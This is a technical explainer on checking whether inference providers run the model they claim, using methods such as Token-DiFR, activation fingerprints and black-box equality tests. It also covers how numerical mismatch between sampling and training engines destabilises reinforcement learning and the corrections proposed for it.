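The simplest check, generating the answer again and looking for any difference, usually fails because computers round after each addition, so the result of a long sum depends on its order. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

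A language model computes its logits through many long sums, and a tiny rounding difference in those sums can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. Every later token then has a different context. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time, but the test produced 80 different outputs, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All the outputs agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

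Thinking Machines found that identical requests can produce different outputs mainly because batch size changes with how many other people are using the server, and the software divides its sums differently for different batch sizes. A more common explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. With new routines that kept the order of addition fixed, all 1,000 outputs were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers.

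Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that exact agreement doesn't require special routines if the provider keeps detailed enough records. The verifier needs the processor type, the exact weights, the software versions, the batch size at every step, and how the provider splits the model across processors. With these fixed, different processors of the same type gave identical results, except for a few models with weights compressed to integers, where one routine added partial sums in whatever order they finished. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on ordinary processors. In a test on one part of a small Qwen model, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's.

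Exact checks are very sensitive because a single mismatch is enough. Suppose a fault changes the numbers in 0.8% of answers, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted at first. The chance of finding at least one changed answer among k random ones is

1 − 0.992^k

which reaches 99% at about 570 answers. A benchmark that graded the final answers needed more than two million questions in the earlier example.

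A provider and its verifier may have different hardware, so the check has to tolerate rounding differences and still detect faults. The verifier scores the provider's tokens one position at a time, using the provider's own preceding text as context, because two separately generated texts may diverge for harmless reasons.

### Average surprisal under the reference

In cross-entropy checking, the verifier uses the reference's probabilities to compute the average surprisal of the provider's tokens. The verifier then compares this average with the average for honest runs.

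Karvonen and colleagues measured average token surprisal for Llama 3.1 8B. Their reference model used 16-bit weights and sampled at temperature 1 with top-k = 50 and top-p = 0.95. They also counted the tokens that the reference's top-k or top-p cut would have removed, but left them out of the averages because their surprisal is infinite.

| Provider's setup | Average surprisal | Tokens outside the reference's cut |
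|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 0.50 nats | 0.04% |
| Honest, on another type of GPU | 0.51 nats | 0.04% |
| Wrong random seed | 0.51 nats | 0.04% |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 0.53 nats | 0.29% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.56 nats | 0.92% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.62 nats | 0.85% |
| Top-p of 0.85 | 0.37 nats | 0% |

Quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, saves memory and computing, so a provider has a reason to do it without telling customers. Four-bit weights raised the average by 0.06 nats. Single tokens have a standard deviation of 0.92, so this difference would take about 2,100 tokens to reach three standard errors if the tokens were independent. The last column gives a faster signal. About nine in a thousand tokens from the 4-bit model are ones the reference would have excluded, compared with fewer than one in a thousand from an honest run. Honest runs have some because rounding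 can move a token across the cut.

The average also depends on the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers has lower cross-entropy than a list of random ones, even if the provider sampled both correctly. Subtracting the reference's entropy at each position should remove much of this effect. This would be the excess-surprisal test again, but with probabilities computed outside the suspected server.

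A faulty setup can also match an honest provider's average, by accident or on purpose. For example, a provider could lower the temperature of a quantized model until the two averages agree.

The wrong seed left the average unchanged because its tokens were still sampled from the right distribution. Cross-entropy measures only how plausible the tokens are under the model. A stricter check would test whether the sampler should have picked exactly these tokens.

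### Token-DiFR

A sampler gets its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed, so a verifier who has the seed can repeat the draw. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses this to make sampling nearly predictable.

It works most directly with the Gumbel-max method of sampling, which vLLM and most other modern inference programs use. For each token, the sampler draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and converts it to Gumbel noise:

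g = −ln(−ln r)

It then picks the token with the highest total

s(v) = u(v) + T g(v)

where u(v) is the logit and T the temperature. This selects each token with exactly the probability that the softmax function would give it. The verifier repeats the process:

1. It runs the reference over the prompt and the provider's tokens to get the logits at every position.
2. It applies the same top-k and top-p cuts, regenerates the noise from the shared seed and adds it to the logits.
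3. It finds the token with the highest total, which is the one the reference would have picked.
4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The difference is zero if the two tokens are the same.
5. It caps very large differences, including the infinite ones from tokens outside the reference's cut.

As an example, we use the textbook prompt "So long and thanks for". We keep three of its words, set the temperature to 1, and suppose the seed produces the noise below.

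| Token | Logit | Noise | Total | Score if the provider returned it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.05 | 0.73 nats |
| the | 0.9 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0 | 1.03 nats |
| your | 0.1 | −0.30 | −0.20 | 1.65 | 1.83 nats |

With this noise, the right token is "the". If the provider returned "all", the score is only 0.05, and rounding could explain the mismatch. For example, if the provider's logits were 1.23 for "all" and 0.87 for "the", its totals would be 1.43 and 1.42, and "all" would win. If the provider returned "your", rounding would have had to shift the logits by 1.65, which suggests a fault.

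Surprisal, however, is lowest for "all", which the sampler shouldn't have picked. The surprisal of "your" is 1.83 nats (a probability of 16%), which is unremarkable. Without the seed, all three words are reasonable draws.

The score also works well for detecting the lost-top-token fault. If a sampler loses a token of probability p, and there is no top-k or top-p cut, the formulas give an average score of −ln(1 − p) at that position. This is 3.5 at position A but only 0.58 after "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, so the score is highest where the loss does the most damage. The verifier needs only the tokens and the seed, so the check works whether the provider logs raw or processed probabilities.

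To set a threshold, the verifier collects scores from honest runs on all the hardware and software it considers acceptable. It then averages the scores over a batch of tokens and raises an alarm if the average is too high for an honest run. Karvonen and colleagues found that a good choice of cap on individual scores could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores generally worked well for quantization. Rare sampler faults needed a higher cap because they show up in a few very large scores.

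### How many tokens it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models in nine configurations each: one reference, four honest variations with different GPUs or software, and four with a deliberate error. Each configuration answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens per answer. The researchers report roughly a million tokens per configuration, although their tables list between 0.4 and 0.8 million.

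The share of tokens that matched the verifier's choice was:

| Provider's setup | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, other GPUs or a different split | 99% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Honest, Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| KV cache in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

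The reported summary figure of over 98% holds for the two smaller models but not for every honest setup of the largest. Even with the wrong seed, most tokens match, because one token usually has so much of the probability that the noise hardly matters. The check therefore needs many tokens, since a quantized model gives no evidence of a fault at positions where it picks the same token as the reference.

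Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest case. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and a small rounding difference might change which parts a token goes through. The table gives Token-DiFR's AUC on this model when the honest runs covered several GPU setups. The "strict" columns count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 still means random guessing.

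| Tokens | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache | 8-bit cache, strict | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The best-known result is an ordinary AUC above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but a monitor that must avoid false alarms would need closer to 1,000. Detecting the 8-bit cache typically took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. Even these counts are only about the length of one or two long answers. Cross-entropy needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens to detect some of the same errors, such as quantization.

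Token-DiFR was poor at detecting the temperature error. With the right seed, a temperature of 1.1 makes all the noise 10% larger and changes the choice only where two totals were already close. The score can't exceed a tenth of the difference in noise between the two tokens, so if the noise differs by 2, the score is at most 0.2, which is easy to mistake for rounding. Cross-entropy detected this error because a higher temperature raises the average surprisal of the whole text.

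Another experiment simulated a sampler fault that, at 1% of positions, ignored the probabilities and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 tokens. Token-DiFR detected both versions in Llama 3.1 8B with fairly small batches. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, cross-entropy did better than Token-DiFR on the top-32 fault, and the average Token-DiFR score couldn't separate the top-2 fault from honest runs. Picking from the top 2 returns the most likely token half the time, so the fault chose the second most likely token at only about one position in 200, and averaging the scores obscured those few tokens.

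Setting every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging solved the problem, giving an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens. Using the same GPUs and software for the provider and the verifier also helped, with even the smallest errors showing up within a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend running several scores side by side, since they all come from the same logits and take little extra computing.

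### Fingerprints of the activations

A provider willing to change its software can supply much stronger evidence. In Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, the provider multiplies the several thousand activation values at a position by a random matrix to produce a fingerprint of perhaps eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large distance between the fingerprints means the original activations differed too.

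This comparison gives evidence at every position, even where the two runs pick the same token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and 16 were enough for the 8-bit cache. When the provider and verifier used matching hardware, fingerprints that detected the 8-bit cache added less than one byte per token. With an A100 GPU at the provider and an H200 at the verifier, the same accuracy required about seven bytes per token, compared with 32 for an earlier method called TOPLOC.

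Activation fingerprints don't check the sampler, so a provider could write any text, run the right model over it and send correct fingerprints. Checking both the fingerprints and the tokens should therefore help to locate a fault. If the fingerprints match but the tokens don't, the error is probably in the sampler or its settings. If the fingerprints differ, something went wrong before sampling.

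### Tests that need no shared seed

Customers usually have neither the seed nor the activations, but they can collect answers and compare them with answers from the reference. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If the provider runs the right model, its answers should resemble the reference's answers as much as they resemble each other. The test statistic is

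average agreement within the provider's answers + average within the reference's − 2 × average between the two

Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sources agree at only 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, whereas it should be close to zero if the sources matched. To judge whether 6 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

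The test detected altered models with a median success rate of 77.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in the text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than a dollar.

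The rank-based uniformity test needs only one answer per prompt from the provider. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare that answer with 100 answers from the reference model. They score each answer by the average log-rank of its tokens, where a token's rank is its position when the reference model's possible next tokens are ordered from most to least likely. If the provider's answer scores higher than 90 of the 100, its percentile is 0.9. Over many prompts, percentiles from the right model should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an uneven spread suggests a different model. In their trials, log-rank separated models better than log-probability or entropy.

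The test detected 4-bit quantization fairly often but missed milder changes. Zhu and colleagues averaged its detection rate over cases where the share of answers from the quantized model ranged from none to all. The average was 39% to 64% across three models with 4-bit weights. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, it was 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. Each trial used up to 3,000 of the provider's tokens, so much of the gap between this test and Token-DiFR probably comes from the missing seed.

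Formatting can mislead these tests. One service left out the space at the start of its answers, and the equality test flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The rank test had flagged the same service in only 19% of trials, because it compares ranks rather than text.

Neither test can find a fault that affects few requests. If 1% of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 contains about one of them, so a pass is weak evidence of faithful service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the equality test to compare answers from resellers of access to commercial models with answers from the official services. The test flagged one reseller's GPT-5 on two benchmarks. The paper cautions that a pass doesn't certify faithful service, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

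Biases in a model's answers can also identify it. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) repeats prompts such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100" and uses the distribution of answers as a fingerprint. GPT-4.1 showed the same kind of bias when it called heads on every coin flip.

### Log-probabilities from the provider

Log-probabilities would let customers run a more sensitive check, because they can differ even where the provider and the reference pick the same token. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method, LOGIC, that compares the 20 most likely tokens at selected positions. But Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that users usually don't get the logits and receive at most a little extra information, such as the top five log-probabilities. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), a customer normally gets only the answer's text and whatever details the provider chooses to attach.

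Some services reveal more about their token probabilities. In 2025, Toney-Wails and Wails recorded the 20 most likely tokens from both GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model. A list of this length is too short to calculate exact entropy but long enough to compare individual tokens with a reference. A customer would also need to find out whether the reported probabilities are raw or processed.

Reported log-probabilities aren't independent evidence, because a dishonest provider could invent them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists limiting the information customers receive as one way a provider could make an audit harder.

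Closed models are the hardest to check because only the developer has the weights for a reference computation. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that a customer can compare a service only with its own past answers, which can reveal a change but can't show which version was correct. If the model had a fault from the start, the past answers would reflect it too.

A developer could let outsiders check a closed model without giving them the weights. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs the reference in 32-bit precision inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor, and compares the resulting logits with those of the live service. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation are another option but are still too slow for everyday use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one that took 803 seconds for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model.

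### Which differences count as faults

The verifier has to decide how much numerical difference to accept, and no statistical test can settle this. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the honest run on Hugging Face software matched the reference at 95% of tokens, while the run with an 8-bit cache matched at 96%. A threshold that accepted the first would also have accepted the second. Karvonen and colleagues judged that the Hugging Face run differed too much and left it out of their main set of honest runs, but they note that a user could reasonably choose otherwise.

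A small audit of real services had the same problem. In November 2025, the audit sent 2,000 prompts at temperature zero to five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero there is no random draw to repeat, so the verifier needs no seed. Groq's scores fell between those of the 16-bit reference and an 8-bit cache, close to what it advertised, and SiliconFlow's were near those of its advertised 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra scored higher. Cerebras and DeepInfra turned out to use an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. The high scores were therefore evidence of a different setup rather than poor quality. A dishonest provider could also pass this kind of audit by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

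Some common methods of serving models take extra work to verify. With speculative decoding, for example, each token may be an accepted proposal from the draft model or a replacement drawn by the main model. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the provider record which happened at each position so the verifier can repeat the right calculation, but they didn't test this.

A reference that matches the provider's hardware and software makes the check more sensitive, but also makes it more likely that both runs contain the same defect. If a compiler error removes the most likely token on both machines, the tokens will agree and every Token-DiFR score will be zero. A reference on different hardware with independently written software would probably reveal the error, but the extra rounding differences would hide smaller faults. A provider that controls both sides can run both kinds of reference,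 the matched one to look for small changes and the independent one to look for shared defects.

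## Probability disagreements between two engines running the same model

A comparison like the one between a provider and a verifier also arises in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program scores them. An update to the weights then makes the tokens of the better answers more likely and those of the worse answers less likely. One program, the sampling engine, generates the answers, and another, the training engine, computes the update.

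Developers use separate engines for sampling and training because the two jobs suit different software. Sampling engines such as vLLM and SGLang generate text one token at a time for many requests at once. Training engines process each finished answer in a single pass and compute gradients, which measure how each weight affects the tokens' probabilities. The same weights should in theory give the same probabilities in both engines, but the engines round differently, and developers often run the sampling engine at lower precision to save time. Researchers call the resulting gap the training-inference mismatch.

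### The difference at one token

Let q be a token's probability in the sampling engine and p its probability in the training engine. The per-token log-probability difference is

δ = ln p − ln q

This is the token's surprisal in the sampling engine minus its surprisal in the training engine. It is zero if the engines agree and negative if the training engine gives the token a lower probability than the sampling engine does.

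Even small errors make δ negative on average, because the sampling engine is more likely to draw tokens whose probabilities it overestimates. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 in the training engine, but 0.6 and 0.4 in the sampling engine. The average δ is 0.6 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.5/0.4), or about −0.02 nats. The negative of this average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

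Many differences are harmless. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares both engines on the start of a sentence by Qwen3-8B, "The problem states that there exist real numbers". At most tokens, δ was close to zero, but at "that" the training engine assigned a probability of 0.56 to a colon and a line break instead. Either continuation would have been fine. In a training run with a smaller Qwen model, the average size of δ stayed small in every batch, but the largest value was often close to 1, so the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7.

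### One bad token in LongCat-Next

*LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports a much larger difference, which appeared while training a model for text, images and sound to answer questions about images. Some answers went wrong after only one or a few bad tokens. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling engine but only about 0.01 in the training engine. For the other tokens in the same answer, the average difference was about 0.001.

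Only a comparison of the two engines reveals the anomaly at such a token, because the sampling engine's log would have shown no drop in confidence. The sampling engine's probability of 0.4 corresponds to a surprisal of 0.92 nats, lower than that of the harmless "At" in the logic puzzle. In the training engine, the surprisal was about 4.6 nats, so δ was about −3.7.

The rest of the answer continued from the bad token and became unreliable. Both engines processed the same damaged text from that point on, so they may well have assigned similar probabilities to the later tokens. Training on these answers made the garbled tokens more likely in future ones. Entropy and the mismatch rose together until the reward fell. An entropy monitor would eventually have detected the problem, but only after the model had begun learning from its own garbled text.

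One bad token barely changes an average over a long answer. If one token in a 10,000-token answer differs by 0.39 and the others by 0.001, the average difference rises only from 0.00100 to 0.00104. Some corrections adjust the whole answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' p/q ratios. If the other tokens agree, a single δ of −3.7 changes that mean from 1 to 0.9996, so the correction does almost nothing.

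The LongCat team therefore checked every token separately. They discarded an answer if |p − q| exceeded a threshold at any position, or if the answer's entropy was unusually high for its batch. Because they used both filters, their results don't show how much each one contributed.

### Training with matched engines

Reward can fall during training for many reasons, including poor settings or a faulty scoring program. To isolate the effect of mismatch between the engines, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose log-probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. VeXact uses the same model code and kernels as the training engine and adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size.

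The clearest test used REINFORCE, a simple training method that makes one update from each batch of answers. With vLLM as the sampling engine, Qwen3-30B-A3B improved at first but got worse after step 280, whereas with VeXact it kept improving.

| | vLLM before the decline | vLLM after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Reward on AIME 2024 | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

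This is strong evidence that numerical disagreement can ruin training by itself, since the two runs differed only in the sampling engine.

A second experiment used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a more common method that makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the current weights are no longer the ones that generated the answers. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's contribution by a ratio r, the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and limits how far r can move from 1. The old probability can come from the training engine, which scores the answers again with the old weights (recomputation), or from the probabilities that the sampling engine recorded (bypass).

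Recomputation and bypass both failed with Qwen3-1.7B. Under recomputation, training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Under bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it remained around 0.93. VeXact also did better when the comparison was repeated with two other random seeds and with a Llama model.

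### Why the divergence measures stayed flat

Developers often watch for trouble with two estimates of the KL divergence, averaged over all the tokens in a batch:

K1 = −ln r

K3 = r − 1 − ln r

In the recomputation run, both stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling.

Averaging was one reason K1 and K3 missed large disagreements on individual tokens. K1 can be positive or negative, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If one token has an r of 2.72 and another an r of 0.37, their K1 values are −1 and +1, and the average is zero. K3 is never negative, so its values don't cancel, but a few large values barely change the average when most are small. The K3 values of these two tokens are 0.72 and 0.37, which would raise the average of a 100,000-token batch by about 0.00001.

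The other reason, probably the more important one, was the choice of probabilities. Under recomputation, both probabilities in r come from the training engine, so r measures how far the latest updates have moved the model and doesn't directly compare the training engine with the sampling engine. Under bypass, the denominator is the sampling engine's probability, and K1 and K3 both rose noticeably. A monitor for this mismatch has to compare the two engines at the same weights before averaging.

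Recomputation shifted tokens' contributions to the update more for answers that had scored below average than for those that had scored above it. The mismatch was therefore distorting what the model learned in a consistent direction, not just adding random noise.

Bypass avoids this error but has another, because the gradients are still computed from the training engine's probabilities, and an update that improves those may not improve the text that the sampling engine generates. In the first ten steps of a run on school-level mathematics problems, updates moved the log-probabilities of 17.3% of tokens in the wrong direction, compared with none when using VeXact.

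### How a small bias can grow

LongCat-Next's failures began with a few extreme tokens, but small differences at ordinary tokens can also add up. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) starts from a case where every answer gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The updates then cancel on average only if the engines agree.

At a position with two possible tokens, the first might have a probability of 0.50 in the training engine and 0.51 in the sampling engine. The sampling engine draws it slightly too often, so the average update raises its logit in proportion to the difference, 0.01. If the sampling engine never changed, the training engine's probability would rise to 0.51 and stop. But the sampling engine regularly receives the new weights, and the same error makes its probability slightly too high again. The token's probability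 therefore keeps rising, even though it never earns more reward than the other token.

Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update drift. They write s for the gradient of a token's log-probability, called the score, and R for the reward. With averages taken over the sampling engine's choices at one position, the expected update is:

average of R·s = (average R)(average s) + covariance of R and s

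The first term is the drift, which doesn't depend on which token earned the reward. The covariance is the useful part. Subtracting the average reward of a group of answers, as is usual, reduces the drift but doesn't remove it, because some positions are more likely than others to lead to a right answer.

Their correction, score centering, subtracts the average score at every position, which in the example is exactly the unwanted 0.01. The calculation needs the sampling engine's whole next-token distribution, but storing that for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens each would take about 20 terabytes. They therefore store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the training engine's distribution. In their tests, this worked as well as using the full distribution.

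### What each correction removes

The corrections act at different points in this process, so they also leave different errors behind.

| Remedy | What it corrects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | How much each token counts in the update | Text that follows a bad token, and some drift |
| Rejecting answers with extreme tokens | The bad token and everything after it | Small differences at ordinary tokens |
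| Higher precision | Part of the rounding error | Other differences between the two programs |
| Matched kernels | Numerical differences between the engines | Old weights, and errors that both engines share |
| Score centering | Drift | Errors in the covariance term |

Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by p/q, where p is the token's probability under the training engine and q is its probability under the sampling engine. Tokens that the sampling engine draws too often then count for less, and those it draws too rarely count for more. This correction is right on average, but a token with a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.0001 would get a weight of 100, so a single occurrence could dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling prevents this by capping the weight, often at 2.

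The cap in truncated importance sampling did not affect LongCat-Next's bad tokens, because their weight was already only about 0.025. Despite this small weight, the method delayed the collapse by only a few steps. A likely explanation is that the small weight applied only to the bad token itself. If the engines agreed about the tokens after it, those tokens would have had weights close to 1, and the model would have continued to learn from them.

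In the VeXact experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the method that came closest to matching VeXact combined truncated importance sampling with rejecting whole answers whose probabilities differed too much between the two engines. Rejection worked better when it compared the engines at the same weights than when it also counted changes from recent updates. However, it discards some useful answers, and it's hard to choose a threshold without a matched engine for comparison.

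Changing the number format or matching the two engines' kernels can reduce the mismatch at its source. Most of these runs used bf16, the 16-bit format involved in Anthropic's lost-token bug. FP16 is also 16-bit but has finer steps and a smaller range. Marek and Ryabinin cite earlier work in which switching both engines to FP16 greatly reduced the mismatch. Matched kernels can eliminate the numerical part of the mismatch, but they take considerable engineering and usually run more slowly.

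### The dispute over causes

Marek and Ryabinin argue that accumulated drift causes the instability and the size of the mismatch matters less than the feedback between the engines. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B while storing the sampling engine's numbers in fewer and fewer bits. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, training was stable over 800 steps without correction. In the harshest setting, score centering reached a training accuracy of 30%, truncated importance sampling reached 12%, and every other method reached less than 5%.

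The stable 8-bit run is hard to reconcile with the VeXact study, where the same family of model got worse after 280 steps with an ordinary vLLM engine. Marek and Ryabinin suggest that researchers disagree about how unstable training is because mild drift takes longer to cause visible damage. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 8-bit run used a lower-precision engine, lasted longer and stayed stable. Answer length may have mattered, because the VeXact run allowed up to 20,480 tokens, whereas Marek and Ryabinin used short answers, which offer fewer chances for an extreme token to spoil the rest. The training data and other settings also differed.

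In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put more emphasis on rare, large disagreements in mixture-of-experts models. They found that rounding explains most of the small differences between the engines' logits, but not the largest ones, which became more common when the engines sent a token through different experts at more layers.

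They also argue that p/q is a poor measure of the disagreement because it depends on how confident the model was. They use the difference in log-odds instead:

ε = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

The first two rows below have almost the same ε, but very different values of δ. The third is the LongCat-Next case.

| q | p | Absolute difference | δ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | −0.009 | −2.3 |
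| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.089 | −2.2 | −2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.39 | −3.7 | −4.2 |

In the measurements, the spread of ε changed by less than a factor of two across positions ranging from very uncertain to almost certain. A fixed threshold on ε is therefore useful for detecting faults, because it treats disturbances of the same size alike at every level of confidence, whereas a fixed threshold on δ mostly flags positions where the model was uncertain anyway.

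Their correction, calibrated importance sampling, limits e^ε, which lowers the cap on p/q as confidence rises. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
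| IcePop (ignores tokens with extreme ratios) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Calibrated importance sampling | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The new method had the highest average each time, but it never led the next best by more than 0.7 points, with three training runs per method. On Qwen1.5-MoE, its lead depends on the chosen threshold, since every other positive threshold tested gave a lower average than IcePop. Score centering was not tested. FP16 helped very little, which suggests that finer rounding did not remove the disagreements that mattered in these models.

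A third explanation is that the two engines often have different weights as well as different arithmetic. To save time, developers let the sampling engine continue with old weights while the training engine moves on. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by computing a third probability, p_old, in the training engine with the sampling engine's weights:

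ln p − ln q = (ln p − ln p_old) + (ln p_old − ln q)

The sampling and training engines disagree on probabilities because of policy lag, which comes from the change in weights, and numerical discrepancy. When the sampling engine ran at low precision, the numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. When it kept old weights instead, the policy lag grew a hundredfold, because each biased update moved the training engine further from the sampling engine and made the next update more biased.

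The best correction depended on which source of mismatch was larger. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles after 40 training steps. Training without either source of mismatch gave 46.5% accuracy.

| Correction | Low precision | Old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

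Importance sampling corrects for the lag only while the importance weights of different tokens stay fairly even. Li and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, which is one divided by the average squared importance weight. If one token in 100 has a weight of 10 and the rest have 0.91, the effective sample size is 0.55, so the batch carries little more than half the information its size suggests. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, importance sampling began to fail at the step where the effective sample size fell below one half. Li and colleagues' method copies the current model weights to the sampling engine when this happens. It also centres the numerical discrepancy and limits the lag. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model with old model weights, the method reached 31.7%, about the same as combining the two existing corrections, but on the larger model the copying prevented collapses.

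These runs are short, and their baseline for sound training uses vLLM in bf16, the kind of engine that failed in the longer VeXact experiments. So they are better evidence about old weights and low precision than about the slow damage an ordinary engine might cause.

In *Regularized Score Centering*, Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026) also found that score centering can fail when the training engine's weights move far from those that generated the answers. A token's value depends on what the model writes next, and the recorded answers contain only the old model's continuations. Their method adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Combined with truncated importance sampling, it scored highest on all six tests that require a series of actions. On one of them, the game BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as much as the best competing method, so the competing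 methods had barely learned the task.

The findings agree more than the competing methods suggest. Marek and Ryabinin themselves found that score centering must be combined with importance sampling when the weights are old. The main open question is how much damage comes from steady drift and how much from rare extreme tokens. Answering it would require testing all these corrections on the same model, with the same answer lengths and both kinds of mismatch.

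### Which engine is wrong?

A large gap between the two engines' probabilities probably comes from the computation or the records, because genuine uncertainty and model faults would appear in both engines. The same applies to a gap between an engine and a reference computation.

Several ordinary causes have to be ruled out before the gap counts as a fault. The sampling engine may have old weights, which Li and colleagues' third probability can reveal. It may also record processed probabilities while the training engine computes raw ones. The engines may also score different tokens, because the training engine may split a word differently if the sampling engine passes on text instead of token numbers.

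Any remaining gap shows that the engines computed different results, but not which one was right. Marek and Ryabinin note that either engine can have bugs that are hard to detect, and cite as an example an August 2026 repair to the attention code in FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels. In the LongCat-Next case, the garbled text after the bad tokens suggests that the sampling engine was at fault. Without such a symptom, a probability of 0.4 in one engine and 0.01 in the other could equally come from an error in the training engine.

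Computing the probabilities a third time, in 32-bit precision, could help show which engine is more accurate. Only the answers with extreme differences would need this, so it wouldn't take much computing. If the third computation also gave about 0.01, the sampling engine's 0.4 would probably be wrong.

With mixture-of-experts models, two engines can disagree even when both are working correctly, because rounding can change which experts process a token. An engineer can test for this by making the training engine use the same experts as the sampling engine. If the gap in probabilities disappears, the difference in experts caused it.

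VeXact's success doesn't prove that the training engine's probabilities were correct, because VeXact would reproduce any error in the code it shares with that engine.
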